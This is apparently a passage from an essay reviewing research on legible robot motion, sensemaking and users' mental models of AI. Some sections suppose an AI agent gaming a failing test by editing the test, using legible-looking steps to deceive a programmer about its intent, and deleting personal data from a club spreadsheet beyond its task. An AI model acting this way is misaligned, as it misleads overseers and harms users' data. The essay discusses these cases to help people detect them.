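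Other participants imagined how the character would reach for an object and then rated how well the video matched. The predictable movement matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and all five gave different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the side. Another thought it could move only one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The calculation had used a single idea of efficiency that these observers did not share.

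A second experiment tested how far a robot should exaggerate. In the two-cup case, swinging further out always raises the formula's score, so a program that maximises it will eventually choose absurd paths. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient a path could be, and showed 297 people paths made under different limits. Legibility rose with moderate exaggeration and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Confidence was highest for the moderate version, and those who saw the most extreme version were more likely to believe that the robot was going for neither goal.

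Legible movement also seems to help people work with a robot. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that legibility and predictability improved performance and made the collaboration more fluent when a person and a robot shared a physical task.

### Beyond reaching for cups

Reaching is a special case because anyone can see whether a hand is taking an indirect path. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extended legibility to plans made of separate actions, such as loading a parcel or stacking a block. For each possible goal, their program divides the length of the best plan by the length of the best plan that includes the actions observed so far. If the first takes ten steps and the second takes twelve, the ratio is 0.83. The program treats goals with higher ratios as more probable. It generates up to 200 plans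 that reach the true goal and picks the one with the highest legibility score after subtracting a penalty for length.

The researchers tried this on nine standard planning problems, with four possible goals in each test. With no penalty, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest ones and 2.09 times as long. A small penalty reduced these ratios to 1.16 for legibility and 1.36 for length, and a larger one removed nearly all of the gain in legibility. Results varied widely between problems. When the simulated observer could see every action, plans for stacking blocks became 2.4 times as legible but more than six times as long, partly because the program found loops of pointless actions that signalled the goal. In an intrusion-detection problem, it found no plan more legible than the shortest.

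Persiani and Hellström also describe legible policies in a companion paper, *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026). A policy is a learned rule for choosing an action in each situation. Theirs controlled a simulated agent that had to get through tunnels while walking on cells of one colour as much as possible. To make the policy legible, they rewarded actions that would help an observer tell which colour the agent favoured, and the agent learned to avoid the other colours. Its legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.48, while the share of tunnels it completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99 to 95 per cent. Pushing legibility further raised the score only to 0.51 and lowered the share to 87 per cent.

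These results suggest that legibility sometimes requires little sacrifice, but only if the simulated observers resemble real ones. Persiani and Hellström did not test the plans or the policies on people, and they list testing the plans this way as future work.

### What the observer has to know

To behave legibly, an agent needs a correct model of what the observer knows and expects. Persiani and Hellström illustrate this with a scout robot that searches a building for people while a commander follows it on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that the map doesn't show, so it has to choose a route that looks purposeful on the commander's map, even if that means crossing difficult ground. In their policy work, they assume that the observer's model has the same structure as the agent's own, which is convenient but may well be wrong for somebody who knows little about robots. If the two models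 differ too much, behaviour alone won't be enough, and the agent has to correct the observer's model by explaining, a method called model reconciliation.

The agent also needs a list of the goals the observer has in mind. The probabilities in the cup example add up to 1 because A and B are the only options. If the observer thinks the robot might be reaching for the light switch on the right, the same swing would suggest the wrong goal.

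People can sometimes infer a goal that isn't among those they were given. In Baker and colleagues' third experiment, no letter marked where the dot might stop along the way. Participants inferred a stop when the dot made a large detour, and became more confident when it passed through the same spot from several starting points. Someone who watches an agent do a task only once can't compare several attempts in this way.

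### Clicks, edits and tool calls

A software agent acts by clicking, editing files and making tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a search engine. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test (a test is a short program that checks whether another program works). The agent might repair the faulty program, or it might change the test so that the fault no longer shows. Opening the test file is a sensible first step either way, so the programmer can't tell from it which the agent will do. But if the agent first writes a script that reproduces the fault, the programmer has some evidence, because the script is useful for repairing the program and mostly wasted effort for changing the test. If the extra effort were 0.2 for the repair and 1.5 for changing the test, as with the cups, the programmer could be 79 per cent confident that the agent would repair the program.

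So a software agent could be legible by choosing, among reasonable ways of doing a task, one whose early steps rule out the alternatives that worry the user. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a photo collection may worry that it will delete the originals. The agent could start by copying everything to a new folder, which would make little sense if it were about to delete the originals without a backup.

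People will probably learn less from watching a software agent than from watching a robot arm. Observers learn from detours because detours take extra effort, but a software agent can open fifty files in a few seconds, and hardly any of them will look like wasted effort. Its most informative actions may be the ones that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, and by then it may be too late for the user to object. The user also has to know what an action is good for, and a person who can't program won't see why the script points to a repair. And a single command can change hundreds of files without showing any of the changes on the screen.

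In Persiani and Hellström's simulations, the effect of an incomplete view depended on the task. In a problem about delivering goods, legible plans were three times as legible as the shortest ones if the observer saw everything, but only 1.15 times as legible if 80 per cent of the information about the actions was missing. In the intrusion-detection problem, however, the advantage grew slightly when information was missing.

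When actions are hard to read, an agent can describe a few of them in advance. *The Mirror Agent Model* summarises a user study in which a simulated robot told people some of the steps in its plan and they guessed its goal. People identified the goal much faster when the robot gave the most informative steps first than when it listed the steps in order or in reverse. On average, the most informative steps were those that directly brought about part of the goal. So the programmer would learn more from "I will change how the program calculates discounts" than from "I will open the project folder". The agent is now explaining its behaviour in words, but it uses the same calculation to decide what to mention.

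### Purposes that aren't there

Behaviour can look purposeful when it isn't, as when a faulty sensor stopped the self-driving car just as the pedestrians arrived. The formula for the two cups has no option for a fault. People are less rigid than the formula, and some participants decided that the robot was going for neither goal, but it had moved very strangely. A small fault that made it move towards a plausible goal would be much harder to notice. Similarly, an agent that edits the right file by accident looks just like one that understood the problem.

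An agent can also mislead observers deliberately. Dragan showed that the mathematics used to make a robot's movements legible can also be used to make them deceptive. A robot that can calculate which movement will make people think it is reaching for cup A can use that movement on its way to cup B. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) devote a chapter of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* to such techniques, which include hiding a goal from some observers while making it clear to others. They point out that a model of what people expect is as useful for manipulating people as for cooperating with them.

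This limits how far users can rely on legible behaviour as evidence. By definition, legible motion leads the observer to infer the correct goal, but the observer can't check that inference until the end. An agent that intended to change the test could easily write the script first, and the programmer would be just as confident that it was making a repair. She would have to look at the edits to find out what the agent did.

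## How do people make sense of a machine that surprises them?

An observer who expects a robot to reach for one of two cups can work out which one. But if a machine does something that fits none of the goals she had in mind, she has to work out what is going on before she can ask a more precise question. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a theory of this kind of sensemaking, drawing on cases involving fire commanders, nurses and soldiers.

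### Data and frames

Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, proposed that people always begin with some perspective, however minimal, which they called a frame. A frame may be a story, a map, a script or a plan. A few facts bring a frame to mind, and the frame then affects which other facts a person looks for, notices or ignores. The account is known as the data-frame theory because facts and frames influence each other.

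Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay on a business blog, quotes an example from a 2007 chapter by Klein and other colleagues. On a Marine Corps exercise in the desert, a sergeant saw an enemy tank take cover and reported it. A brigadier general saw the same tank, but he knew that tanks tend not to operate alone. He looked where a second one was likely to be, found it, and continued this way until he had located a whole tank company and its command post. The sergeant had the same desert in front of him, but most of what the general found was not data to him.

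The facts that bring a frame to mind are its anchors, and the theory holds that people use no more than three or four. In another case from the chapter, an army captain tried to explain why two helicopters had collided. He knew it had happened at night, so he suspected trouble with night-vision goggles. When he heard the weather had been bad, he blamed the clouds. Then he learned that one helicopter had a load hanging from a sling, and thought the weight had stopped it from slowing down. He was satisfied only when he found out a change of wind had forced the pilots into a U-turn they had not rehearsed, with the loaded helicopter at the back. The captain changed his mind easily, but people who start from a wrong anchor often find it much harder, because they interpret later facts in light of it.

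### The missing column

*FOCUS*, a report for the US Army (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), divided sensemaking into six activities. An invented case can illustrate all six. Leila, the secretary of a running club, asks an AI agent to tidy the membership spreadsheet. She sees blank rows disappear, duplicate entries merge and dates take on a single format. She concludes from these three anchors that the agent is clearing up clutter.

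She then elaborates this frame, or adds to it. She notices that the agent has cut full addresses to the town name. Shorter entries look neater, so she thinks no more about it, and she expects the agent to standardise the phone numbers next.

Instead, the column of birth dates disappears. The column was full, and Leila needs it to put runners into age groups for races, so it wasn't clutter. She starts to question the frame, as people do when something violates their expectations.

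She may still preserve the frame by reasoning that the spreadsheet also has a column of age groups, so perhaps the agent removed the birth dates because they were redundant. Sieck and colleagues call arguments like this "knowledge shields". They can be correct, since not every odd fact matters. But someone who keeps explaining odd facts away has become fixated on the frame, and one misreading leads to the next.

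Leila isn't quite convinced, so she compares two frames. Either the agent thought the birth dates were redundant, or it meant to delete the empty column beside them and deleted the wrong one. She looks for facts that would tell these apart. The age-group column is half empty, so the birth dates were not redundant. The empty column is gone too, so the agent did not delete the birth dates in its place.

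Now she needs a new frame. She looks through everything the agent has changed for new anchors and finds that the email addresses are gone too. She also notices that the file is called "members_website".

This leads her to reframe the agent's actions as preparing the list for publication by removing personal information. She had put the shortened addresses down to neatness, but now thinks they were part of the same job. Her goal also changes from getting one column back to restoring all the personal details and telling the agent that the list is only for the committee.

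People don't always go through the activities in this order. Leila could have stopped at the redundant birth dates and never discovered what the agent was doing.

She also didn't need to know how the agent works. She relied on fragments of causal knowledge, for example that people remove private details before they publish a list, and that a program may treat a file name as a hint. Sieck and colleagues think that even most experts work this way, because nobody can have a complete mental model of a complex, open system. Experts instead assemble a model "just in time" from fragments. A lasting mental model of a particular machine can supply some of these, but on this account an expert's main advantage is having more fragments.

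### Officers and ambiguous reports

The evidence for this comes mostly from specialists in information operations, military work that aims to influence what people in a conflict believe and decide. In their first study, Sieck and colleagues interviewed six experts and six novices. Each read 11 to 17 situation reports, one at a time, and commented on what was happening. The reports were based on real incidents from peacekeeping in Bosnia and mixed several storylines with irrelevant messages. In one scenario, an unsolved sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which spread when refugees moved to another camp.

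Everybody looked for connections, even among the irrelevant messages. The experts found more connections and paid more attention to what the army could do about the situation. They also questioned the quality of the reports more often, while novices tended to take reports at face value and were more likely to dismiss important ones as noise. The novices lacked knowledge, but they made the same kinds of inferences as the experts, and the researchers concluded that teaching them to think like experts would help little.

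The researchers later reanalysed the comments of 11 participants, five of them experts. Experts hedged less than novices, devoted more of their comments to decisions, and tended to work out what was happening before suggesting what to do. None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual level, although with 11 people only a very large difference would have been. When people were making sense of the situation, just over 60 per cent of their statements elaborated a frame and about a third questioned one. Experts and novices did not differ significantly in this.

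A larger study had 60 participants: 20 laypeople, 23 novices who had nearly finished their training, and 17 people with field experience, including four whom colleagues had named as experts. They read about two real incidents. In Afghanistan, a provincial governor who supported the government had met adversaries of the United States, left town for two or three weeks and given a roundabout answer when an officer confronted him. In Kosovo, American forces escorted Serb students to college by bus. At first, between 60 and 80 students rode each day, but the number fell to ten when the forces replaced the armoured escort with a single guard.

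| What participants did | Laypeople | Novices | Field experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned the evidence against the governor | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Said that judgement of the governor should wait | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Took Afghan culture into account | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| Asked why the students had stopped riding | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| Asked who was really making the decision | 5% | 9% | 29% |

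People with field experience were more likely to ask the two questions about the bus that could have led to the right answer, that mothers were keeping the students off it. But only five of them (29 per cent) did, and only three of all 60 participants thought of the families. Since 73 per cent of participants had recognised the drop in riders as the central problem, people can evidently notice an anomaly without asking what caused it.

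The study also produced mixed evidence on fixation. People with field experience considered more explanations of the governor's behaviour than novices (an average of 1.4 versus 0.8), but not significantly more than laypeople. They were also initially more confident than laypeople that they understood the situation, although the information was ambiguous. Experience may therefore help people ask better questions without making them less sure of their first impression.

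### Is each step believable?

In the data-frame theory, people drop a frame when too much fails to fit it, but the theory explains little about how they judge this. To explain it, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, proposed that a surprise prompts a person to build a story that leads from one state of affairs to the next. At each step, she imagines whether the causes she knows about would produce the next state. She moves on if they would; otherwise there is a gap, which she feels as mental strain.

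She can try to close the gap by gathering information, doubting the data, making an assumption or adding to the story. She stops when the whole story seems plausible. If explaining away the gaps takes too much effort, she loses faith in the story and looks for another. For Leila, the step from "the birth dates were redundant" to "the agent removed them" seemed plausible until she looked at the age-group column.

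The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how hard it can be to make sense of a surprise when a machine supplies the data. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched off. In Klein and colleagues' interpretation, the pilot believed that the aircraft's computers made a stall impossible, and did not know that this protection had gone. He kept climbing. A stall warning sounded and then stopped because the aircraft had become too slow for the system to give warnings, which must have seemed a good sign. When the other pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, so lowering the nose seemed to the pilots to be a mistake. All 228 people on board died. Others have put more weight on the pilot's inadequate training, but on either account he lacked causal knowledge that would have made sense of the warning.

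People can also reject a true story because a false one seems more plausible. In 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane about to attack. Neither story fit all the data. He found it harder to explain away the facts that didn't fit an airliner, so he rejected that story, and his ship shot down an Iranian airliner.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Klein and colleagues chose 23 of the 73 cases from their earlier study of explaining because these had richer detail and more reliable sources. Klein alone reviewed them, imagining himself as the person trying to understand the events. Someone with a different theory might have interpreted them differently.

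### Good enough for whom?

The organisational theorist Karl Weick had already argued in 1995 that people making sense of events look for plausibility more than accuracy. They need a good story that lets them get on with what they are doing, and they usually cannot tell at the time whether it is accurate. Like Klein, he thought that people build their understanding from a few cues.

But Klein's theory mostly describes what goes on in one person's head, while Weick's gives other people a large role. In Weick's theory, a person's conclusions depend on who taught her, who will judge those conclusions and what sort of person she thinks she is. Leila might have to explain the missing column to the club's committee. If she had persuaded them to use the agent, she would have a reason to prefer the explanation that it removed something redundant, while a colleague who had opposed using it would have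 a reason to prefer the explanation that it made a mistake.

In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) applied Weick's ideas to explanations of AI. They argued that researchers had concentrated on improving the explanation and paid too little attention to the person receiving it. One of their examples is a radiologist who uses a program to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The program's heat map highlights areas in the lungs, which makes sense, but also markings near the edge that depend on how the X-ray was taken. Other researchers had found that real systems relied on such markings. The radiologist could take the highlighted markings as a sign that something is wrong with the program. Or she could decide that the patient had probably coughed and moved, and accept the diagnosis even though the heat map contains evidence against the program.

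Kaur and colleagues therefore suggested ways to make users more sceptical, borrowing from organisations such as air traffic control that avoid disasters by constantly looking for small failures. A diagnostic program could describe patients who had similar symptoms but a different diagnosis, list the factors it gave the least weight, or flag cases where its diagnosis is uncertain. Members of a medical team could each review a diagnosis alone before discussing it, so that somebody is more likely to object.

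They did not test any of this. They also claimed that people understand less when they see an explanation before they have had time to think. That may be true, but in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on exercise recommendations, making their own choice first did not stop people from following the AI's mistakes.

### When the user can correct the evidence

An ordinary decision-support system offers one frame, its recommendation, perhaps with supporting data. A user who has a different frame can only accept or reject that recommendation. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that user and machine should both be able to revise the evidence and the hypotheses. The proposal builds on Miller's idea of "evaluative AI", which helps people weigh several hypotheses instead of recommending one.

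They turned the data-frame theory into a simple procedure. A person or a program extracts evidence, E, from the raw information and uses it to retrieve a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis H gets a score, s(E, H), between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence. The search ends when the best hypothesis reaches a threshold, δ:

max s(E, H) ≥ δ

If no hypothesis meets the threshold, the person looks for more evidence, thinks of more hypotheses, or both, and scores the hypotheses again. Suppose Leila's threshold is 0.8. "Clearing up clutter" might score 0.9 at first but only 0.4 once the birth dates are gone. She would then have to keep looking until she thought of publication, which might score 0.95.

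Zheng and colleagues' prototype helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. The program identifies features that dermatologists look for in an image, such as streaks, and then predicts the diagnosis from those features. If the doctor thinks the program has misjudged a feature, she can correct it, and the list of possible diagnoses changes. In their example, a correction adds melanoma to the list. She can also mark a suspicious area and have the program suggest what it might be, or add a diagnosis of her own. The screen shows the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and distinguishes what the doctor has confirmed from what only the program has detected.

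This gives the doctor something to do when she disagrees with one step in the program's reasoning. It would help most with comparing frames, and is weaker on questioning them. If "the birth dates were redundant" had scored 0.8, Leila would have stopped there. The formula also adds new evidence without reinterpreting the old, whereas Leila reinterpreted what she had already seen when she realised why the agent had shortened the addresses. A doctor using the prototype can, however, revise a feature by hand. Zheng and colleagues planned to evaluate the prototype with dermatologists but had not yet done so.

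### Explanations that help people doubt

Suppose Leila had asked the agent why it deleted the birth dates, and it had answered, "To simplify the file." This answer is brief and plausible, but because it suits what she already believes, it adds detail to a frame she ought to abandon. The advice to fit an explanation to the listener therefore has a limit, since an explanation that fits a listener's wrong idea of what is happening may do harm.

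A better answer would be, "I removed birth dates, email addresses and street addresses because I took this list to be for the website." This gives her a rival frame and groups the changes that support it. The agent only has to state faithfully what it took the task to be, without guessing what she was thinking.

A rival frame may help more than a general warning to be careful. People find it difficult to look for what is wrong with their own idea, and they often manage it by trying out another. The chapter that Commoncog quotes describes an experienced nurse looking after a premature baby. The monitor readings were normal, but the baby was limp and unresponsive, which was unlike her. Over the day, the nurse noticed one sign of infection after another, before the laboratory confirmed it. The nurse's suspicion gave her a reason to take seriously small changes that a colleague might have dismissed,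 although this could be called confirmation bias, since most of what she noticed supported the suspicion.

Sieck and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kevin Dunbar, in which people tried to discover how certain genes control others. All of them began with a wrong hypothesis, and their simulated experiments gave results that did not fit it. Those who tried to explain the unexpected results tended to find the mechanism, while those who kept looking for support for their hypothesis never did. The participants apparently chose these goals themselves, so the better reasoners may have been more likely to pursue the unexpected results. Even so, the experiment suggests that an explanation should direct attention to whatever doesn't fit.

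Klein and colleagues recommend that designers flag discrepancies for users. A self-driving car, for example, might alert its user when two sensors give conflicting readings. Flagging a discrepancy between what a machine did and what its user expected would be harder, because the machine would first need information about what she expected. Flagging everything unusual wouldn't solve the problem, because according to Commoncog, Klein's group repeatedly found that analysts performed worse when they had too much data.

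More doubt is not always better, either. The captain of the Vincennes questioned the story that the plane was an airliner, which was true. Some of Kaur and colleagues' suggestions would encourage general scepticism, which could lead users to reject good advice as well as bad. Leila needed facts that distinguished one frame from another, such as the half-empty column of age groups.

### Does the theory predict anything?

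People can easily recognise their own thinking in the data-frame theory, which may be a weakness. The theory fits whether someone drops a frame after a surprise (reframing) or keeps it (preserving the frame). To predict which will happen, it would have to specify how much contrary evidence makes someone drop a frame, and from whom that evidence must come.

In *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Attfield, Fields and Baber find the theory useful but think the term "frame" covers too much, because it includes both general beliefs, such as that tanks tend not to operate alone, and beliefs about a particular situation, such as that there is a second tank behind the ridge. They also argue that people use several frames at once, that the theory neglects people's values, and that making sense of something can mean acting well without being able to put it into words. Finally, a frame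 need not be in anybody's head. In a military exercise they studied, an analyst identified enemy units from intercepted radio messages by crossing out rows in printed tables of radios and call signs. Part of what the analyst knew was on paper, and other members of the team had already filtered the messages.

Klein and his co-authors claimed in 2006 that the theory offered testable, non-obvious hypotheses, and some of its claims do seem testable, such as the limit of three or four anchors. Another, according to Commoncog, is that experts commit to a frame early and correct it when it fails, instead of keeping an open mind. A single expert who did otherwise in a natural setting would count against the theory. But Commoncog advises anyone who finds such an expert to check whether somebody else performs better, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

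People with field experience in Sieck and colleagues' study were about twice as likely as laypeople to say that judgement of the governor should wait. They may have been keeping an open mind, or they may already have had a frame and been careful about what they said. The two people who coded the answers also agreed only 56 per cent of the time on whether a participant had suspended judgement, so the results don't settle the question. In the earlier reanalysis, coders could not reliably separate all six activities and used three broader categories. The evidence that people do the kinds of things the theory describes is therefore better than the evidence that there are exactly six of them.

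The plausibility transition model makes a more precise prediction, that people will abruptly stop trying to repair a story once its parts fit together, instead of gradually trying less as the story improves. An experiment could test this, but Klein and colleagues only proposed it.

Weick's account is even less definite. *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective* notes that researchers have called it a theory, a lens and a framework, and that it has attracted surprisingly little scholarly criticism. Some of the claims that Kaur and colleagues derived from it are also vague. For example, they claim that the order in which people see explanations affects what they understand, but a designer can't tell from this which order to use.

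A designer can still use a good description to find where an explanation might fail. To show that the resulting designs work, researchers would have to plant a mistake like the one in Leila's spreadsheet. They would give some users an ordinary summary of the changes and others a statement of what the agent took its task to be, then count how many in each group found the mistake.

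## How do users' mental models go wrong, and what repairs them?

Leila pieced together her explanation of the missing column from fragments while looking at the spreadsheet. Someone who uses the same machine every day also forms a more lasting picture of it, which she uses to decide which tasks to give it and when to check its work. If that picture is wrong, she may trust the machine with the wrong tasks long before anything surprises her.

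### Two senses of "mental model"

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird used the term "mental model" for a representation that people build to reason. According to his theory, a listener who hears that a printer is to the left of a lamp, and the lamp to the left of a plant, pictures the three objects in a row and sees that the printer is to the left of the plant, without applying any rule of logic. The theory also predicts mistakes. If the listener hears instead that the printer and the plant are both to the left of the lamp, two arrangements are possible, and a listener who pictures only one may draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

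Donald Norman, who studied how people use everyday devices, used "mental model" to mean something longer-lasting, a user's picture of a particular device. In the same year, he described these pictures as incomplete and unstable. People forget details, mix up similar devices and keep habits they know are unnecessary. For example, users of pocket calculators pressed the "clear" key several times because that was easier than remembering when one press was enough.

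Researchers on explainable AI mostly use "mental model" in Norman's sense. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a user's understanding changes constantly with what she sees a system do, and explanations can refine it. Johnson-Laird's sense matters too, because the user has to reason with her picture of a machine to predict what it will do, and she can make a mistake even if the picture is right.

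### How to measure one

Researchers have to infer a person's mental model from what she says and does. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes several ways to do this. In a prediction task, the user sees a new case and predicts what the system will do. This is quick, but people can be right for the wrong reasons, so the paper recommends also asking how confident they are and why they expect that result. In a diagramming task, the user draws the parts of the system and how they affect each other, and the researchers compare her drawing with an expert's. She can also explain the system in her own words, but this may change the mental model they are trying to measure, because people understand things better when they explain them to themselves.

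Mueller and colleagues thought that combining prediction tasks with interviews was promising. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, suggest interview questions such as "Why do you think the AI system did that?" Mueller and colleagues also mention asking people why a system might fail, which is probably a harder test. Somebody who believes an image classifier recognises objects the way people do will predict most of its labels correctly, but won't expect it to confuse a turtle with a rifle, a mistake Hoffman and colleagues cite.

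### Zips and can openers

Asking people how well they understand a device is easier than these methods, but the answers can be misleading, as Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

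Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's overestimate of how well they understand something. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Later studies also found the illusion in experts and children.

One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they heard. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it to a phone rather than learn about radio waves. People who can connect it may therefore feel that they know how it works. Similarly, someone who can get good summaries from a chatbot may feel that she understands how it produces them.

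People may also mistake what they could easily look up for what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make information easier to get. If so, an assistant that can explain itself at any time might make users feel they understand it before they have asked it anything.

Trying to explain how a zip works made people judge their own understanding more realistically, but it did not teach them the mechanism. They needed somebody else's explanation, or a zip to take apart, to learn that.

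### What 73 explanations had in common

Klein and colleagues studied how people explain complicated things, particularly complex systems and technologies, by analysing existing accounts of 73 cases. These were real explanations that mattered to the people involved. But the researchers could not vary an explanation and see whether the learner understood more, so the study is better evidence about what explainers do than about which explanations work.

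Their models of local and global explaining start from different needs. If a satnav sends a driver off an empty motorway and she is surprised, the explainer can infer that some belief led her to expect something else. If she only wants to know how a satnav works, the explainer has to find out by other means what she already knows and where to begin.

The study also found that several common beliefs about explaining were mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues, who include three of the study's four authors, discuss two of them. One is that explanations of a single event (local) are separate from explanations of how a system works (global). In the cases studied, people often gave particular instances when explaining a system, and often generalised when explaining a single event. The driver, for example, might hear that the satnav had a report of an accident ahead, and that it always weighs such reports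 against the length of the detour.

The other mistaken belief is that explaining is like spoon-feeding, with the learner swallowing whatever the explainer prepares. DARPA's research programme had started from a diagram of this kind, in which the system generated an explanation, the user received it, and her understanding, trust and performance improved. In the 73 cases, however, learners were actively trying to make sense of both the device and the explanation. Their resulting beliefs are partly their own work, so they may differ from what the explainer meant.

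Hoffman and colleagues conclude that explainers should help people explain things to themselves. They cite a nutrition experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, in which an AI system gave some participants explanations without the recommendations they supported. Those participants made better decisions and learned more than participants who saw both. Apparently people think harder about an explanation if they have to draw the conclusion themselves.

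### The smallest correction that will do

If a user's false belief makes a machine's behaviour look wrong, a program might be able to calculate which belief to correct. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for doing this with robots and other agents that plan their actions. In this method, a model is an explicit list of what is true at the start, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The agent has its own model and an estimate of the user's.

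The agent chooses the plan π* that costs least in its own model. If another plan costs less in the user's model, the user will wonder why the agent didn't choose that one. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns the user's model into a new model, M′. Chakraborti and colleagues call it complete if

C(π*, M′) = C*(M′)

where C(π*, M′) is the cost of the agent's plan in the corrected model and C*(M′) is the cost of the best plan in that model. The aim is to find the complete explanation with the fewest corrections. Every correction must agree with the agent's own model, so the agent can't justify its plan by inventing a convenient fact.

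Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. A nurse believes that the main corridor takes 3 minutes, the back corridor 5 and the basement 7, so she is puzzled when the robot takes the back corridor. She doesn't know that builders have blocked the main corridor, that a slow door adds 3 minutes to the back corridor, or that a slow lift adds 2 minutes to the basement route.

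| What the nurse has learned | Main corridor | Back corridor (the robot's route) | Basement | Does the robot's route look best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 min | 5 min | 7 min | No |
| Slow door and slow lift | 3 min | 8 min | 9 min | No |
| Blocked corridor | Closed | 5 min | 7 min | Yes |
| Blocked corridor and slow door | Closed | 8 min | 7 min | No |
| Blocked corridor and slow lift | Closed | 5 min | 9 min | Yes |
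| All three | Closed | 8 min | 9 min | Yes |

The blocked main corridor is enough to explain the robot's route. Without that fact, the other two facts don't help, because the main corridor still looks fastest. So the robot should say only that the main corridor is blocked. This explanation is also contrastive, since the nurse was wondering why the robot didn't take the main corridor.

With three missing facts, a program can check all eight combinations. With twenty there are more than a million, so Chakraborti and colleagues' search first tries corrections that affect the agent's plan or the plan the user would have expected.

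The fourth row of the table shows a weakness of the shortest explanation. If the nurse later discovers the slow door, the basement will look faster and the robot's choice will seem wrong again. An explanation is monotonic if no further correction can undo it in this way. To be monotonic here, the explanation would also have to mention the slow lift.

Chakraborti and colleagues' own example has the same weakness. A robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. A user who doesn't know any of this will wonder why it tucks in its arm. Telling her that it can't move otherwise is enough to justify the plan. But if she then learns that it also has to crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step, unless she knows that tucking in the arm makes it crouch.

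The method assumes that the agent knows the user's model and that the user is as good at planning as the agent. Several explanations may also tie for the shortest. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. An agent that knew what users cared about could weight the corrections accordingly.

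Sometimes the agent can avoid explaining by doing what the user expects, an option that Sreedharan and colleagues discuss at length. The hospital robot can't do that, because the corridor it would have to use is blocked.

A minimal explanation corrects only the beliefs that make one plan look bad, so even a perfect one leaves much of the user's model wrong. The nurse still believes that the back corridor takes five minutes, so she will expect the medicine three minutes too early.

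### When the robot is the one that is wrong

The robot in the hospital example is right about everything, but real robots often have false information about their surroundings. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) therefore let the user correct the robot too. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm that people with severe motor impairments can use for everyday tasks.

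The system also doesn't need a full model of the user. It waits for her to ask why the arm can't do something, and a language model compares her question with the robot's records to find out where the two disagree. There are five possible answers:

- The robot has no information about this kind of object, for instance a pineapple.
- It can recognise mugs, but hasn't detected the purple one she means.
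- Nobody has trained it for the action, such as cutting an apple.
- It can pour into a mug, but its records don't show that it is holding a thermos, which it must do first.
- There is no disagreement, and the robot can do what she wants.

The user can then object. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the system changes its record. If the robot has missed an object, the same language model looks for it in the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. If this doesn't work, the system adds the object to its records anyway and asks her to steer the arm towards it.

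This is a sensible way to avoid guessing what users believe, because a question such as "Why can't you grasp the purple mug?" reveals the belief that matters. But a user who doesn't notice a disagreement won't ask. Users can also correct only what the robot has recorded about the current scene, since teaching it new objects or actions often takes an expert. And a user who is wrong about the drawer will replace a true record with a false one.

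### How much should an explanation cover?

Model reconciliation keeps explanations as short as possible. Kulesza and colleagues' 2013 experiment with song recommendations suggests that this isn't always the best way to improve a user's mental model. The experiment varied how sound and how complete the explanations were. An explanation is sound to the extent that its claims about the system are true, and complete to the extent that it covers everything the system does. For example, an explanation that exactly describes only one of the five factors affecting a recommendation is sound but incomplete.

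Making explanations more complete improved people's mental models more than making them more sound. But explanations that were very unsound because they simplified too much lost people's trust. They also demanded more mental effort, despite being simpler, because users had to work out how the explanation differed from what the system did.

In 2015 Kulesza and colleagues went further and let users change the system. Their program sorted messages by topic and showed which words had affected each decision and how much. Users could adjust a word's importance and see the effect. They understood the program 52 per cent better than participants with an ordinary version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. According to Mueller and colleagues, the principles behind this work are that explanations should be iterative, sound, complete and reversible without being overwhelming.

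These effects are large, but the program was simple enough for an accurate account of it to fit on a screen. Nobody can write a sound and complete explanation of a large neural network that a user could read, so the designer has to give up some soundness or some completeness. The 2013 results are a reason to cover more of what affects the output and accept some simplification, but not so much that users can see the explanation is wrong.

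### Updates that break good models

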